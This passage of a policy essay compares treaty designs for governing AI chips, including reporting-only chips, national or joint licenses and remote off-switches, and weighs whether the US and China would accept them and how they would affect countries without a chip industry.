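Whether rivals could accept the plan depends largely on whether a national regulator or a treaty body issues the licenses. If each government licensed the chips in its own territory, it would give up little, but it could also license its own forbidden training run. Other states would still need reports and inspections to check that it was keeping to the limits. Between rivals, this would work much like a treaty with reporting-only chips, though it would help each government control its own companies. It would also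 make abuse at home easier, because a government could switch off the chips of a newspaper or an opposition group. Aarne and Petrie warn that licenses for individual devices would give governments substantially more power over the devices' users.

A treaty body could restrain governments only if its voting rules let it refuse a major power. If two rivals had no third party they both trusted, such rules would also let each rival stop the other's chips.

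The plan also has features that China would probably resist. The paper suggests that the members of the Chip 4 Alliance (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) could help define which chips to register, and it gives those four and the European Union as examples of places that would set production quotas. New export controls could also be grounds for refusing a license, so Beijing might see the plan as the existing American restrictions with an off-switch added.

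The case for binding enforcement is that the incentives to break a voluntary agreement are too strong, which in the model means assuming that the value of winning is high. If that assumption is right, reporting alone is unlikely to be enough, but a state would also gain more by defeating the license check.

### Mixed designs

The most direct compromise is to require all chips to report and to shut off missing ones by withholding their licenses. If either rival could sign licenses by itself, there would be little danger between them from coercion or a one-sided lock failure. But either could secretly license its own missing chips, so the off-switch would work mainly against smugglers, terrorists and countries without a signing key.

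Another compromise divides chips by purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a mutual veto might be acceptable if it applied only to chips for AI research and development, while chips that serve finished models to users kept working. This requires chips that can run models but are of little use for training them. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies to start developing early. But the research chips, which matter most in a race, would still be vulnerable to a lock failure that affected only one side.

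Chips could also enforce a few simple rules and report on everything else. For example, they might block the training of some especially dangerous kinds of model, while developers of other powerful models would have to share verified safety test results. Aarne and Petrie consider this a promising compromise because chips cannot assess every safety question on their own. But if the few enforced rules covered the most valuable kinds of training, a state that defeated them would gain almost as much as it would from defeating chips that enforced every rule.

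### What the rivals would accept, and what others would get

Official statements about chips suggest what each rival would resist. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025, they objected to tracking and location features as well as remote shutdown. Reporting-only chips would therefore not satisfy Beijing if the reports went only to American servers. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require evidence about exported chips but not about chips inside the United States. Both positions come from trade disputes, and either government might accept more in a treaty that bound its rival equally.

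The table compares the main options on four questions. The judgments assume that the two rivals are the United States and China and that they trust no third party.

| Design | Would the rivals join? | Would it be stable? | How could someone abuse it? | What about states that make no chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting-only chips with inspections | Most likely, if both sides can check the reports | Yes, if a short violation gains little; a collapse could start a sudden race | Spying on reports | Their chips keep working, but a sales ban would hurt them most |
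| Licenses from national regulators | Fairly likely | About as stable as reporting | Governments could switch off domestic critics | They control their own chips if they get a signing key |
| Licenses that need both rivals' signatures | Unlikely, especially for the leader | Only until one side defeats the lock | Either rival could coerce anyone | They depend on both rivals |
| Reporting for all, with licenses that either rival can sign | Fairly likely | About as stable as reporting between the rivals | The rivals could act together against others | At least one rival must approve their licenses |
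| Inspectors and an off-switch that needs a joint order | Likely to accept the off-switch, less likely to accept the draft's training limits | About as stable as reporting between the rivals | The rivals could act together against others | The council can disable their chips, and they have no vote on it |

Reporting-only chips seem the best basis for an agreement between the United States and China. Both would find off-switches easier to accept if the switches applied mainly to other countries, but this would make the treaty less fair. The two rivals would in effect have reporting-only chips, while countries such as Brazil or Kenya would have chips that the United States and China could jointly switch off.

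The draft treaty's manufacturing rules have a similar imbalance. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. This would make it harder for a country to build its own chip industry and then leave the agreement. It would also keep countries without a chip industry dependent on those that have one.

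These countries would want something in return. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states access to peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. For AI, Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share leading models through flexHEG devices. A country could run a shared model privately on its own devices, and the developer could not take it back, but the country could not copy the model or remove its safeguards.

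That last promise would give little protection if the chips needed regular licenses from the developer's government, because that government could stop the chips without removing the model. A country that accepted limits on its own AI development in exchange for shared models would therefore have good reason to insist on reporting-only chips, or at least on a permanent right to run those models without a license.
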